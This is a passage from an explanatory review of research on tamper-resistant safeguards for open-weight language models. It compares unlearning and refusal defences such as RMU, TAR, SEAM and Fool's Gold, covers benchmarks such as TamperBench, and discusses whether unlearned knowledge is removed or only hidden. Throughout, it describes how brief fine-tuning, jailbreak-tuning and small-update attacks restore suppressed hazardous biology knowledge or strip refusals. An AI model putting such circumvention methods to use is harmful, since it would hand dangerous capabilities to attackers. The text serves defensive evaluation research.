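| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% | 0.96 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 87% | 0.85 |
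| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 24% | 0.09 |

A good unlearning score did not indicate durability. Representation Rerouting and ELM had the two best scores, but tampering recovered 91% of the knowledge from one and all of it from the other. RMU was the most durable of the methods that left the model useful, but tampering still recovered 71% of the knowledge. Latent adversarial training was meant to make RMU harder to reverse, but tampering raised the score by 32 points with it and 31 without it. This result does not support the technique, but it is only weak evidence against it because it compares just two checkpoints.

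### Recovery within 16 steps

Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. However, four of the nine fine-tuning attacks listed in their appendix ran for 25 or 50 steps, so some of the highest scores in the table may come from runs longer than 16 steps.

The conclusion still holds for the shortest attack. That attack updated the weights once, using 64 passages of text, and raised WMDP accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The passages came from non-hazardous biology papers, so most of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the weights.

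TAR was the exception. Che and colleagues write that only one of the nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points, although the largest gain in their table is 8. They call this robustness "unremarkable" because the model performed so poorly at everything else. That judgment seems fair for a developer who wants to release a useful model.

### Why tampering helps to test closed models

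On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two attacks that fine-tuned the model on biology papers, one using LoRA and the other full fine-tuning, recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. This matters even to a company that never publishes its weights, because users who can't freely fine-tune the model may still find a prompt that no tester thought of. Testers can't rule this out by trying prompts, since there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

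But the company can fine-tune its own copy. If fine-tuning nearly always brings back at least as much removed knowledge as prompting does, then a model that doesn't recover that knowledge after fine-tuning probably won't reveal it whatever users type. Che and colleagues compare this test to designing a building for several times the load it will carry. Fine-tuning also takes little compute. By their count, their fine-tuning attacks needed up to 16 passes through the model, while one of the automated prompt searches needed at least 5,120.

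They checked the finding against a prompt attack developed privately by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Only the minority of the team affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models but worse on the other five, so its result isn't a guaranteed upper limit on the success of prompt attacks. The 65 models also provide less evidence than 65 independent models would, because they are mostly successive checkpoints from eight training runs on the same 8B model.

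The test is also very strict. Fine-tuning brought the rerouted model back to 66%, but no prompt got it above 28%. A company that required resistance to fine-tuning would reject this model, though it may be quite safe when run on a company's own servers. Milder kinds of tampering, such as pruning or fine-tuning on encyclopedia text, correlated with the success of prompt attacks, so they may be better for estimating the actual risk. Che and colleagues tried to predict each model's worst result under prompt attack from four other attack results. Their predictions correlated with the outcomes at 0.77 when they used only prompt attacks and at 0.83 when they could also use tampering, a modest improvement.

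The 11 attacks overlap a good deal. The researchers used principal component analysis, which summarizes a table of results with a few underlying quantities, and found that three of these accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. The most important one separated fine-tuning on biology papers from the other attacks, which fits the earlier finding that resistance to jailbreaks poorly predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

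### How many steps each method adds

Che and colleagues kept the attacks short and measured how much knowledge came back. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise and co-authored the eight-method comparison, later worked with Zeng and colleagues on *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), which set a target score and counted the steps needed to reach it. They fine-tuned unlearned models on four-fifths of the WMDP biology questions and tested them on the remaining 255. They stopped each run when accuracy passed 60%, when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, or after 510 steps. They repeated each attack with five update sizes and three random seeds.

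The table gives the average number of steps at the four larger update sizes. NPO, which Che and colleagues did not test, adapts preference training so that the model treats forget-set text as a rejected answer.

| Model | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|
| No unlearning | 10–30 |
| ELM | 20–33 |
| Representation Rerouting | 23–33 |
| RMU | 23–40 |
| RepNoise | 30–40 |
| NPO, three versions | 30–73 |
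| Gradient difference | 50–223 |
| TAR | 66–126 |

The average of 223 steps for gradient difference comes from very uneven runs. The spread that Rosati and colleagues report suggests that two runs took about 80 steps and one hit the limit of 510.

Even the model with no unlearning needed some training, because it started at about 50% on these questions and the target was 60%. Subtracting that model's steps at each update size gives a better measure of how much work the safeguards added for an attacker. ELM, Representation Rerouting, RMU and RepNoise added between 3 and 23 steps. TAR added between 46 and 96, which is several times more but still very little work.

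At the smallest update size, TAR was still at 31% after 510 steps. A tester who had tried only that setting would have concluded that TAR resists 500 steps of fine-tuning. The setting was weak, but it still took the unprotected model past 60% in 93 steps and ELM past 60% in 120.

The paper's table labels the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the appendix gives the starting model as Llama-3-8B-Instruct and credits the unlearned models to earlier teams, including Che and colleagues, who worked only with Llama 3. The label is therefore almost certainly wrong for the methods that both studies cover. It also follows that the two studies mostly attacked the same models. Their agreement is good evidence about those checkpoints, but it doesn't show that another team's implementation of RMU or ELM would fail equally fast.

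### Three results for TAR

TAR resisted the attacks in the tests by Che and colleagues, failed within about a hundred steps in those by Rosati and colleagues, and failed in the 1,000-step tests by Qi and colleagues. These results are compatible because the attacks differed in length. Most of the shortest attacks ended before the point where TAR usually fails. The TAR models that Che and colleagues trained themselves had also been trained against simulated attacks of 16 steps, about as long as many of the real ones.

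In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, TAR withstood most attacks of 500 steps, but Rosati and colleagues overcame it in about a quarter as many steps or fewer. Their attacks started with small updates, which avoids the overshooting that protects TAR, and used training questions of the same type as those in the test. An attack budget therefore has to specify the method and data as well as the number of steps.

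Short tests are much better at exposing a weak safeguard than at confirming a strong one. A method that fails in 16 steps also fails against anyone who can run 1,000, but a method that survives 16 steps may fail at 70. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which extends the re-testing of defences from two to six, cites a rule from Carlini and colleagues for checking that an attack is long enough. Under this rule, testers plot the attack's success against its length and check that doubling the length makes no difference. Carlini and colleagues also observed that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

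### Measuring the whole attack

A count of steps leaves out what happens to the rest of the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, combine safety and usefulness over the whole course of an attack. They define safety at step *t* as 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP biology, and capability as its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, a set of science questions. They multiply the two and add up the products over an attack of *T* steps:

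$$\text{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt$$

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral. The published formula doesn't divide by the attack length *T*, but the published results are all below 1 for 500-step attacks, so Dahlgren and Muhamed must have divided by it. They test the model every 100 steps and estimate the integral from those points.

Suppose three invented models go through a 500-step attack:

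| Model | Safety during the attack | Capability | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 up to step 400, then 0.35 at step 500 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.75 at the start, then 0.35 from step 100 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.75 throughout | 0.25 | 0.19 |

For model A, the product is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45 at the first five tests and 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.21 at the last. The average over the attack is about 0.43. Testing only before and after the attack would give A and B identical results, although A resisted the attack far longer. Model C is the safest at the end, but it gets the lowest TRI because it performs at chance on everything.

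Dahlgren and Muhamed tested 11 models against four kinds of full fine-tuning. TAR v2 came last, with a score of 0.145 in their table and 0.161 in their text. Across the attacks, it averaged 0.917 for safety and 0.144 for capability. A model that guessed would get about 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability, so TAR answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would on every subject. It was probably failing to give answers the scoring program could read, much as it produced strings of word fragments when Qi and colleagues asked it about basic biology.

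The rest of the ranking is harder to interpret. Llama 3 with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and Llama 3 with Representation Rerouting scored 0.297. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The rerouted model was also a public version trained against harmful requests in general, and had not been trained to forget biology. Microsoft's small Phi-3-Mini ranked first, at 0.358, with no tamper defence. The TRI rates a model as safer if it never learned much biology, so it is better suited to comparing versions of one model than to ranking unrelated ones.

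### Claimed and independently measured resistance

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found a persistent gap between the resistance developers report and what outside testers find. Papers proposing defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but outside testers have found resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning at best. In a 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave a lower figure of a few dozen steps, and perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

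Part of the gap comes from counting examples on one side and steps on the other. A step usually processes several examples, so at ten per step, 10,000 examples make only 1,000 steps. But a gap remains when both are measured in steps. The TAR preprint claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while Rosati and colleagues' attacks needed at most 126 on average once the updates were large enough. Casper and colleagues add that defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, as TAR did.

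Better defences might close the gap and still not stop many attackers. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether finding suitable training data would be a more serious obstacle. It probably wouldn't be for the unlearned Llama 3 models, since training on 64 passages of ordinary biology restored much of what most of the methods had suppressed.

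## Refusal safeguards under tampering

Most of the safeguards in the earlier tests are meant to remove knowledge from a model, so an attacker has to restore it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to train the model to stop refusing, using examples that need not contain the information the attacker wants. This is why ten harmful examples could undo so much of Llama 2's refusal training.

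The difference is easier to see if the chance of a useful harmful answer is split in two:

$$P(\text{useful answer}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{useful} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose a refusing model complies with 2% of harmful requests and could answer 80% of them well. It then answers 1.6% of harmful requests well. If an attack raises compliance to 95%, that rate rises to 76%. An unlearned model that also complies with 95% of the requests but can answer only 5% of them well has a rate of under 5%, and raising its compliance further would barely increase that rate.

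### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain and colleagues measured how well refusals survive tampering in 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of up to 8 billion parameters. Six of their nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, and one disturbs the model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing the weights. The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and fine-tuning attack, with runs of up to 1,024 steps. They reported the most harmful result, so a single poor choice of attack settings could not make a defence look strong.

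Answers were scored with StrongREJECT, in which a second language model judges whether an answer refuses the request and how specific and convincing it is. Scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores indicating more harmful answers. An answer can be specific and convincing but wrong, so the score alone may overstate what an attacker gains.

The researchers therefore counted only attack settings that lowered the model's score by no more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 45%, so an attacked copy had to stay above roughly 40%. Without this limit, the search can select a model that complies with every request but has little knowledge left. When the search maximised harmfulness alone, one attack on Qwen3-8B lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A defence also gets credit under this limit if tampering breaks the model,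 because a broken copy doesn't count as a successful attack.

Even with the cap, the worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The most damaging attack on 14 of the models was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to comply with a particular style of jailbreak prompt.

Meta's refusal training had almost no effect after the malicious attacks. On average, the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 8B both refused about 10% of harmful requests. The Instruct version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing, probably because its training had made it better at following instructions. Small models scored somewhat lower, mostly because they wrote worse answers. After tampering, the 0.6B base version of Qwen3 averaged 0.76 and the 8B version 0.84, though they refused about equally often.

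### Defended versions of Llama 3

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had trained to be more robust, each with a different method: Representation Rerouting, latent adversarial training, TAR, contrastive representation learning (CRL) or ReFAT.

CRL, from Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, extends Representation Rerouting. Rerouting only requires the representation of a harmful text to differ from what it was. CRL also pulls the representations of harmful texts towards one another, so that the model gives them all much the same reply instead of a detailed answer to each. For harmful text, it minimises

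$$\text{ReLU}\big(d(h_\theta, \bar{h}) - d(h_\theta, h_0) + m\big)$$

where $h_\theta$ is the new representation, $h_0$ the original one, $\bar{h}$ the average of the new harmful representations, *d* a measure of distance and *m* a chosen margin. If *m* is 1, and the new representation is 3 units from the average and 2 from its old position, the loss is 2. Once those distances are 1 and 4, the sum is negative and the loss is zero. A matching term for harmless text keeps it near its old position and away from the harmful group.

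Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) introduced ReFAT in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They found that many jailbreaks work by weakening an internal signal that the model uses to recognise harmful requests. ReFAT suppresses this signal during part of training and teaches the model to refuse anyway, so that it no longer depends on that signal alone.

CRL and ReFAT both did well in their developers' tests. CRL cut the success rate of attacks on Llama 3's input vectors from 29% to 5%, and ReFAT cut that of one automated search for jailbreak prompts from 27.1% to 13.3%. But neither was designed to resist fine-tuning, and neither withstood the malicious attacks in *TamperBench*. After those attacks, every defended version except TAR refused between 9% and 13% of harmful requests, about the same as undefended Llama 3. CRL's worst-case score was 0.87, compared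 with 0.88 for the undefended model. CRL helped only when the fine-tuning data was harmless, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, to about 0.76, and refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering. Even before any attack, it was much weaker than the undefended model, scoring about 18% on MMLU-Pro compared with 45%. Some of the loss came from formatting, because TAR failed to name a letter in 22% of its answers. When a language model graded what the answers meant, the score rose only to 24%. The 10% cap does not penalise TAR for its low starting score, because the cap is relative to each model's own score before the attack. For TAR, it allows a drop of only 1.8 points, or about ten of the test's 560 questions, so chance could easily decide whether an attack qualified.

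The size of TAR's benefit depends on the grader. When Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a smaller model trained to predict StrongREJECT scores, TAR's average score under malicious attack was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. There is also some doubt about what this checkpoint was trained to do. The researchers compare its lost ability with the published figures for TAR's biosecurity model. If they tested that model, its training was not aimed at refusals.

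They also trained TAR themselves, along with six other defences, on three models. Their version of TAR lowered the average harmfulness score under malicious attack from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models, which fits the modest gain that Tamirisa and colleagues reported for refusals. With four of the other defences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B scored within 0.04 of their undefended versions. The remaining two defences damaged the Llama models so badly that their MMLU-Pro scores fell below 10%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

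### Weaker attacks

Several of these defences were built for an easier problem. Booster, from Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, is meant for companies that fine-tune their own models on customers' data, a small part of which may be harmful. It trains the model to minimise

$$f(\theta) + \lambda\left[h(\theta) - h\left(\theta - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla h(\theta)\rVert}\right)\right]$$

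Here *f* is the loss on examples of refusals, *h* is the loss on harmful answers, α is the size of one simulated step of harmful fine-tuning, and λ is the weight on the second term. The bracket is the progress an attacker would make in that step. If the step would lower the harmful loss from 2.0 to 1.5, the bracket is 0.5, which training is meant to shrink. Huang and colleagues use the same first-order shortcut as TAR to reduce computation. Booster simulates only one step, so the formula does not limit what happens over the next several hundred.

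Hossain and colleagues gave Booster and a simplified version of TAR a fairer test. They weakened a LoRA attack by limiting it to 64 steps and making only 2% of its data harmful, and searched for its most damaging settings on each undefended model. They tuned each defence against that attack, then searched again for the best attacks on the defended models.

Without a defence, Qwen3-8B and the base version of Llama 3 8B both scored 0.56 after the weakened attack. With a tuned Booster, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 and the Llama base model scored 0.41. The simplified TAR lowered the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. After the full-strength attack, models with any version of either defence still scored 0.82 or higher.

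This is the best evidence that such defences can reduce accidental loss. A business that fine-tunes Llama 3 on its own records might well have a few harmful passages among thousands of ordinary ones, but it would have no reason to search for the settings that do most damage. The experiment did search for them, which made it harsher than an accident, but it also favoured the defenders, who had tuned their methods against this type of attack. Even after tuning, Booster also lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 8 points, which many businesses would notice sooner than any change in its refusals.

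### A test on the 70B model

The researchers also ran a small experiment on Llama-3-70B-Instruct without any added defence. They used one attack, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, and tried 30 combinations of settings. The highest StrongREJECT score was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B model. A 32B Qwen3 model also scored higher than the 8B version, at 0.86 against 0.81.

These results are good evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model's refusals. They are much weaker evidence that larger models are easier to tamper with, because a 70B model also writes more specific and convincing answers, which raises its score even if it refuses just as often. The experiment tested only one attack on an undefended 70B model, so it can't show whether a larger model would have more room to learn a safeguard without losing other abilities or would recover the suppressed behavior faster.

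### Making the model self-destruct

When TAR resisted an attack, the attacked model usually stopped working altogether. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, a method designed to produce this result. SEAM leaves the model trainable on ordinary tasks but tries to make fine-tuning on harmful answers ruin it, so that the attacker gets a model that either still refuses or can't write coherent text.

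The method relies on two gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. A small step of harmful fine-tuning moves the weights by $-s\,g_a$, where *s* sets the size of the step, and this changes the loss on harmless text by approximately

$$-s\,(g_a \cdot g_b) = -s\,\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert\cos\phi$$

where φ is the angle between the gradients. SEAM trains the model to make cos φ negative. If both gradients have length 2, *s* is 0.1 and cos φ is −0.5, one harmful step raises the harmless loss by 0.2. With a cosine of +0.5, the same step would have lowered it by 0.2. Two more terms complete the loss. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker has to take more steps and does more damage on the way, and the other trains the model to refuse.

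The calculation is accurate only close to the released weights, so experiments are needed to show whether the damage builds up over a whole attack. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps, making the updates larger each time. The table gives a harmfulness score from an automatic classifier and the average score on four general tests, where random guessing would score roughly 25%.

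| Attack | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 61.5% | 6.7% | 55.2% |
| Smallest updates | 73.2% | 61.6% | 6.6% | 52.9% |
| Second smallest | 78.0% | 61.3% | 12.6% | 35.5% |
| Middle | 78.4% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 31.1% |
| Second largest | 79.4% | 57.7% | 16.0% | 26.6% |
| Largest | 78.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% |

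The undefended model became harmful at every attack strength and lost little general ability. With SEAM, the model either stayed fairly safe or collapsed. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if it leaves harmfulness above 10% and general ability above 30%. They report that no attack succeeded on Llama 2, their main test model. On Llama 3, the attack with the second-smallest updates succeeded, though the resulting model had lost more than 40% of its original general ability score. SEAM also lowered Llama 3's general ability by about 6 points before any attack, compared with less than 1 point for Llama 2.

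Wang and colleagues tried to repair a collapsed Llama 2 model with 10,000 further training examples and recovered almost nothing. But an attacker can start again from the original file, so they lose only one training run when the model self-destructs. Wang and colleagues leave for future research the testing of attacks that teach the model a harmful task while preserving its other abilities.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reported less favourable results from an outside test of SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. They trained SEAM into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a different set of harmful requests and then fine-tuned the model. It gave harmful answers to 73.4% of test prompts, compared with 76.6% without SEAM. With TAR, the rate was 50.4%, but the MMLU score fell from 68.0% to 47.4%.

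### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

Kuo and colleagues (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reported that attackers can defeat safeguards such as TAR and SEAM without any fine-tuning. These models still contain the knowledge needed to answer harmful requests, so blocking one way of removing their refusals does not block the others.

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues proposed ART, a countermeasure meant to keep a model refusing after one of these attacks. It simulates the attack during training, much as TAR simulates fine-tuning, and developers can add it to other safeguards. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ART reduced the attack's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. When ART was combined with TAR, the two kinds of attack succeeded 67% and 43% of the time, respectively. On a much smaller Gemma model, ART alone also raised the share of harmless requests that the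 model refused from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that no defence they tested fully protects a model, and argue that a lasting one would have to remove the harmful knowledge. *INSEP* (2026) is the most recent work on defences with ART's aim.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) instead assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals. The training leaves the released model's behaviour largely unchanged, but once someone strips out its refusals, the model tends to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. In the earlier formula, this lowers usefulness even though compliance rises. The method met its targets on seven of eight models, none of them from the Llama family. On those seven, 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw after the attack, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence.

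An attacker can sometimes get around this by asking the same question many times and comparing the answers. On one 14-billion-parameter model, combining 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the prompts, and the rate was considerably higher on some other models. Russinovich also notes that the defence does not work if an unprotected copy of the same model is public. That rules it out for Llama 3, and the same objection applies to every other safeguard added to Llama 3 since its release, because anyone can still download Meta's original weights.

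## Was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Fine-tuning attacks restored most of the suppressed knowledge in the unlearned Llama 3 models, but this alone doesn't prove that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, because fine-tuning can also teach a model new things. For example, if a model's biology score rose from 26% to 60% after an attacker trained it on biology papers, the training might have restored access to knowledge still in the weights, or it might have taught the model the answers again.

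The number of fine-tuning steps needed to recover knowledge doesn't settle whether it was removed or only hidden. A safeguard that fails within 30 steps looks superficial, but nobody knows how many steps a model would need if it had really lost the facts and kept its other knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) make this criticism of earlier tests in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, and add that a method built to slow down fine-tuning would do well on these tests without removing anything.

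Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an attack can raise a score without recovering any knowledge. They used TOFU, a set of facts about 200 fictitious authors, and Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed. Training Phi-1.5 on a few hundred multiple-choice questions about these authors significantly raised its accuracy on questions it had not trained on. The model could not have known the answers beforehand, so Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to accidental patterns in the dataset. A tester who saw the same gain in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

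### A definition of removal

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger proposed defining removal by what would have happened if a fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948, but it could have been founded in 1949, and the training data would then have given that year. In either case, a developer could train a model on the data and then make it unlearn the founding year. If unlearning fully removes the fact, the final weights should not differ predictably between the two cases, though they may differ by chance because training involves randomness.

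Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and *U* the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If 1948 and 1949 are equally likely beforehand, the answer is worth one bit. Weights from which someone could always work out the year contain that whole bit. If someone could work it out 90% of the time, they contain at least 0.53 bits. Only when no method of reading the weights does better than a coin toss is the mutual information zero. A model that knows the year but declines to give it therefore fails the definition, however firmly it declines.

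The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge about the WHO is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago, but it won't help a model choose between 1948 and 1949.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Nobody can rerun history to measure this quantity directly, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a test in four steps:

1. The developer chooses facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, and splits them at random into two sets, T and V.
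2. The developer applies the unlearning method to both sets.
3. An attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T.
4. Testers measure the model's accuracy on V.

Suppose T includes the release of the arcade game Pac-Man in 1980, and V includes Juan Carlos I becoming King of Spain in 1975. Knowing the first date doesn't help to work out the second. If training the model on T also restores the Spanish date, that date must still have been in the weights. This can happen when the unlearning method hid both facts in the same way, so that training that recovers one also recovers the other.

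Deeb and Roger call this attack "retraining on T". Their framework also allows any other attack that uses only the weights and the facts in T. The result that counts is the best one an attacker can get:

$$\max_{\text{attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\text{accuracy}_V\big(\text{attack}_T(U(\theta))\big)\Big]$$

The average is over different ways of splitting the facts. A good unlearning method makes this maximum small.

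### The experiment on Llama 3 8B

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts.

| Dataset | Facts to unlearn | Material to retain |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Questions from five broad groups of subjects | Questions from five other groups |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Educational web text |
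| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | MMLU questions |

The model had learned the facts in the first three datasets during pretraining. The birthdays were invented, so Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning. They split each dataset into five parts of 157 questions and used four parts as T and the fifth as V.

WMDP contains near-duplicate questions, and others that test a skill rather than a fact, so training on one question could help a model answer another. To make the facts independent, Deeb and Roger removed any questions that looked suspicious, leaving 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. For MMLU, they kept whole groups of subjects apart so that T and V came from different fields.

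"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested gradient difference, RMU and a simpler method that trains the model on wrong answers, such as Juan Carlos becoming king in 1978. The unlearning step used facts written as ordinary sentences, but retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, since unlearning should remove a fact however it is phrased. The paper set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5% of its original value.

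To measure what came back, they compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining}}$$

Retraining the original model too accounts for any gain that comes only from practising the question format. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate can overstate the recovered share because it doesn't subtract the 25% that a model gets by guessing. For example, if the retrained original scored 70% and the unlearned model 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88% and the recovered share 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

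The results are averages of two runs with different choices of V, and Deeb and Roger estimate an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points. They also reported results from the retraining settings that gave the highest accuracy on V, which tends to slightly overstate the attack's success. Neither problem is large enough to change the conclusion that the methods hid most of the facts without removing them.

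Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the Years dataset until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, which made the model useless. Retraining still brought back most of the dates, so limiting unlearning to protect the model's other abilities doesn't fully explain why the knowledge survived.

They also ran the test on a model with RepNoise. With a wide enough search over training settings, fine-tuning raised accuracy on V as high as it did for the model without RepNoise.

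### Why invented facts can mislead

The results for the birthdays were different. RMU's recovery rate was again high, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate of 35% means an accuracy of about 35%. When Deeb and Roger retrained a Llama model that had never seen any of the birthdays, its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. The two methods therefore seem to have removed nearly all of what the fine-tuning had taught.

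In an early version of the paper, retraining did recover the facts in the birthday dataset, but that dataset accidentally gave some names more than one birth year. After an ICLR reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found the mistake, repeated the experiment and corrected the paper. The results for the other three datasets did not change.

The corrected result matters because researchers often test unlearning on invented facts, as TOFU does. With invented facts, they know exactly what the model learned and when, and can compare it with a model that never learned them. But the facts a developer wants to remove from a released model, such as hazardous biology, come from pretraining. Gradient difference appears to remove the birthdays but only hide the pretrained facts. A developer who had tested it only on the birthdays would have released the model wrongly confident that the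 hazardous knowledge was gone.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. They found the discrepancy in only one dataset, but *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports something similar for two models that handle both images and text. Knowledge added by fine-tuning collapsed during the first pass through the unlearning data, while knowledge from pretraining faded much more slowly.

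The birthdays might instead have been easy to remove because they were random and so unconnected to the model's other knowledge. A reader suggested this in the comments on Roger's blog post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. Someone replied that isolated facts should then generally be harder to recover than connected ones. Exact years are fairly isolated, so recovery on the Years dataset should have been between that on the birthdays and that on MMLU, but it was about as high as on MMLU. This favours the fine-tuning explanation, though nobody in the discussion had tested it by mixing invented facts into the pretraining data.

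### A harder case, and the limits of the test

Low accuracy on V could also mean that retraining had failed to uncover facts that were still there. To check this, Deeb and Roger built a model they knew was hiding birthdays. They taught it the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% of the questions correctly. Then they applied gradient difference to only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change.

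They also made the hiding as selective as they could by requiring the model to suppress some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. After unlearning, it scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to keep. Retraining on T quickly raised the first score to 83%.

This makes the earlier birthday result more convincing, since retraining can evidently recover hidden birthdays. But Deeb and Roger caution that the model was artificial and that hiding may work differently in natural cases.

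Deeb and Roger also expect the test to miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network. Restoring the facts in T would then not restore those in V. Current methods don't seem to work like this. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) attributes their results to a single mechanism that suppresses all the unlearned facts, so that training on any of them removes it for the rest. A future method might avoid relying on a single mechanism and pass the test without removing any knowledge.

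A safeguard that really blocked fine-tuning would cause the same problem, because it would also block retraining on T and the facts would appear to be gone. The discussion under Roger's post includes an extreme version, in which a model gives hazardous information only when the prompt contains a password and resists all attempts to fine-tune it. The information would still be in the weights, but the test would not detect it. This is hypothetical for now. Attackers have found ways around TAR, RepNoise and similar defences, which is partly why the test works.

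The other limits are more practical. Retraining with many different settings takes far more compute than running a benchmark. Independent facts are hard to collect, and the knowledge behind a skill such as programming may not divide into independent parts. Safety may also not require removal for a model that stays on a company's own servers, although Deeb and Roger point out that developers tend to overestimate how well they have blocked jailbreaks.

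Another reader of the post objected that fast recovery might not prove that the knowledge had stayed. Even if someone could remove everything a model knew about Harry Potter, what remained might constrain the missing knowledge so closely that a little related text would restore it. The objection has some force for connected knowledge, such as the plot of a novel, but much less for independent facts. If the model gives the exact year 1975 again after training on unrelated dates, then what remained after unlearning specified the year, and by Deeb and Roger's definition the information was still in the weights.

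### Recovery from small or loosely related texts

Other researchers dealt with the ambiguity by limiting the attacker to data too small or too distant from the subject to teach the missing answers. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B-beta on ten samples from the retain set, which by design excludes the hazardous material. The RMU version's score on the 1,273-question WMDP biology test rose from 29.9% to 61.6%. The model had scored 64.4% before unlearning, so the recovered share was 93%.

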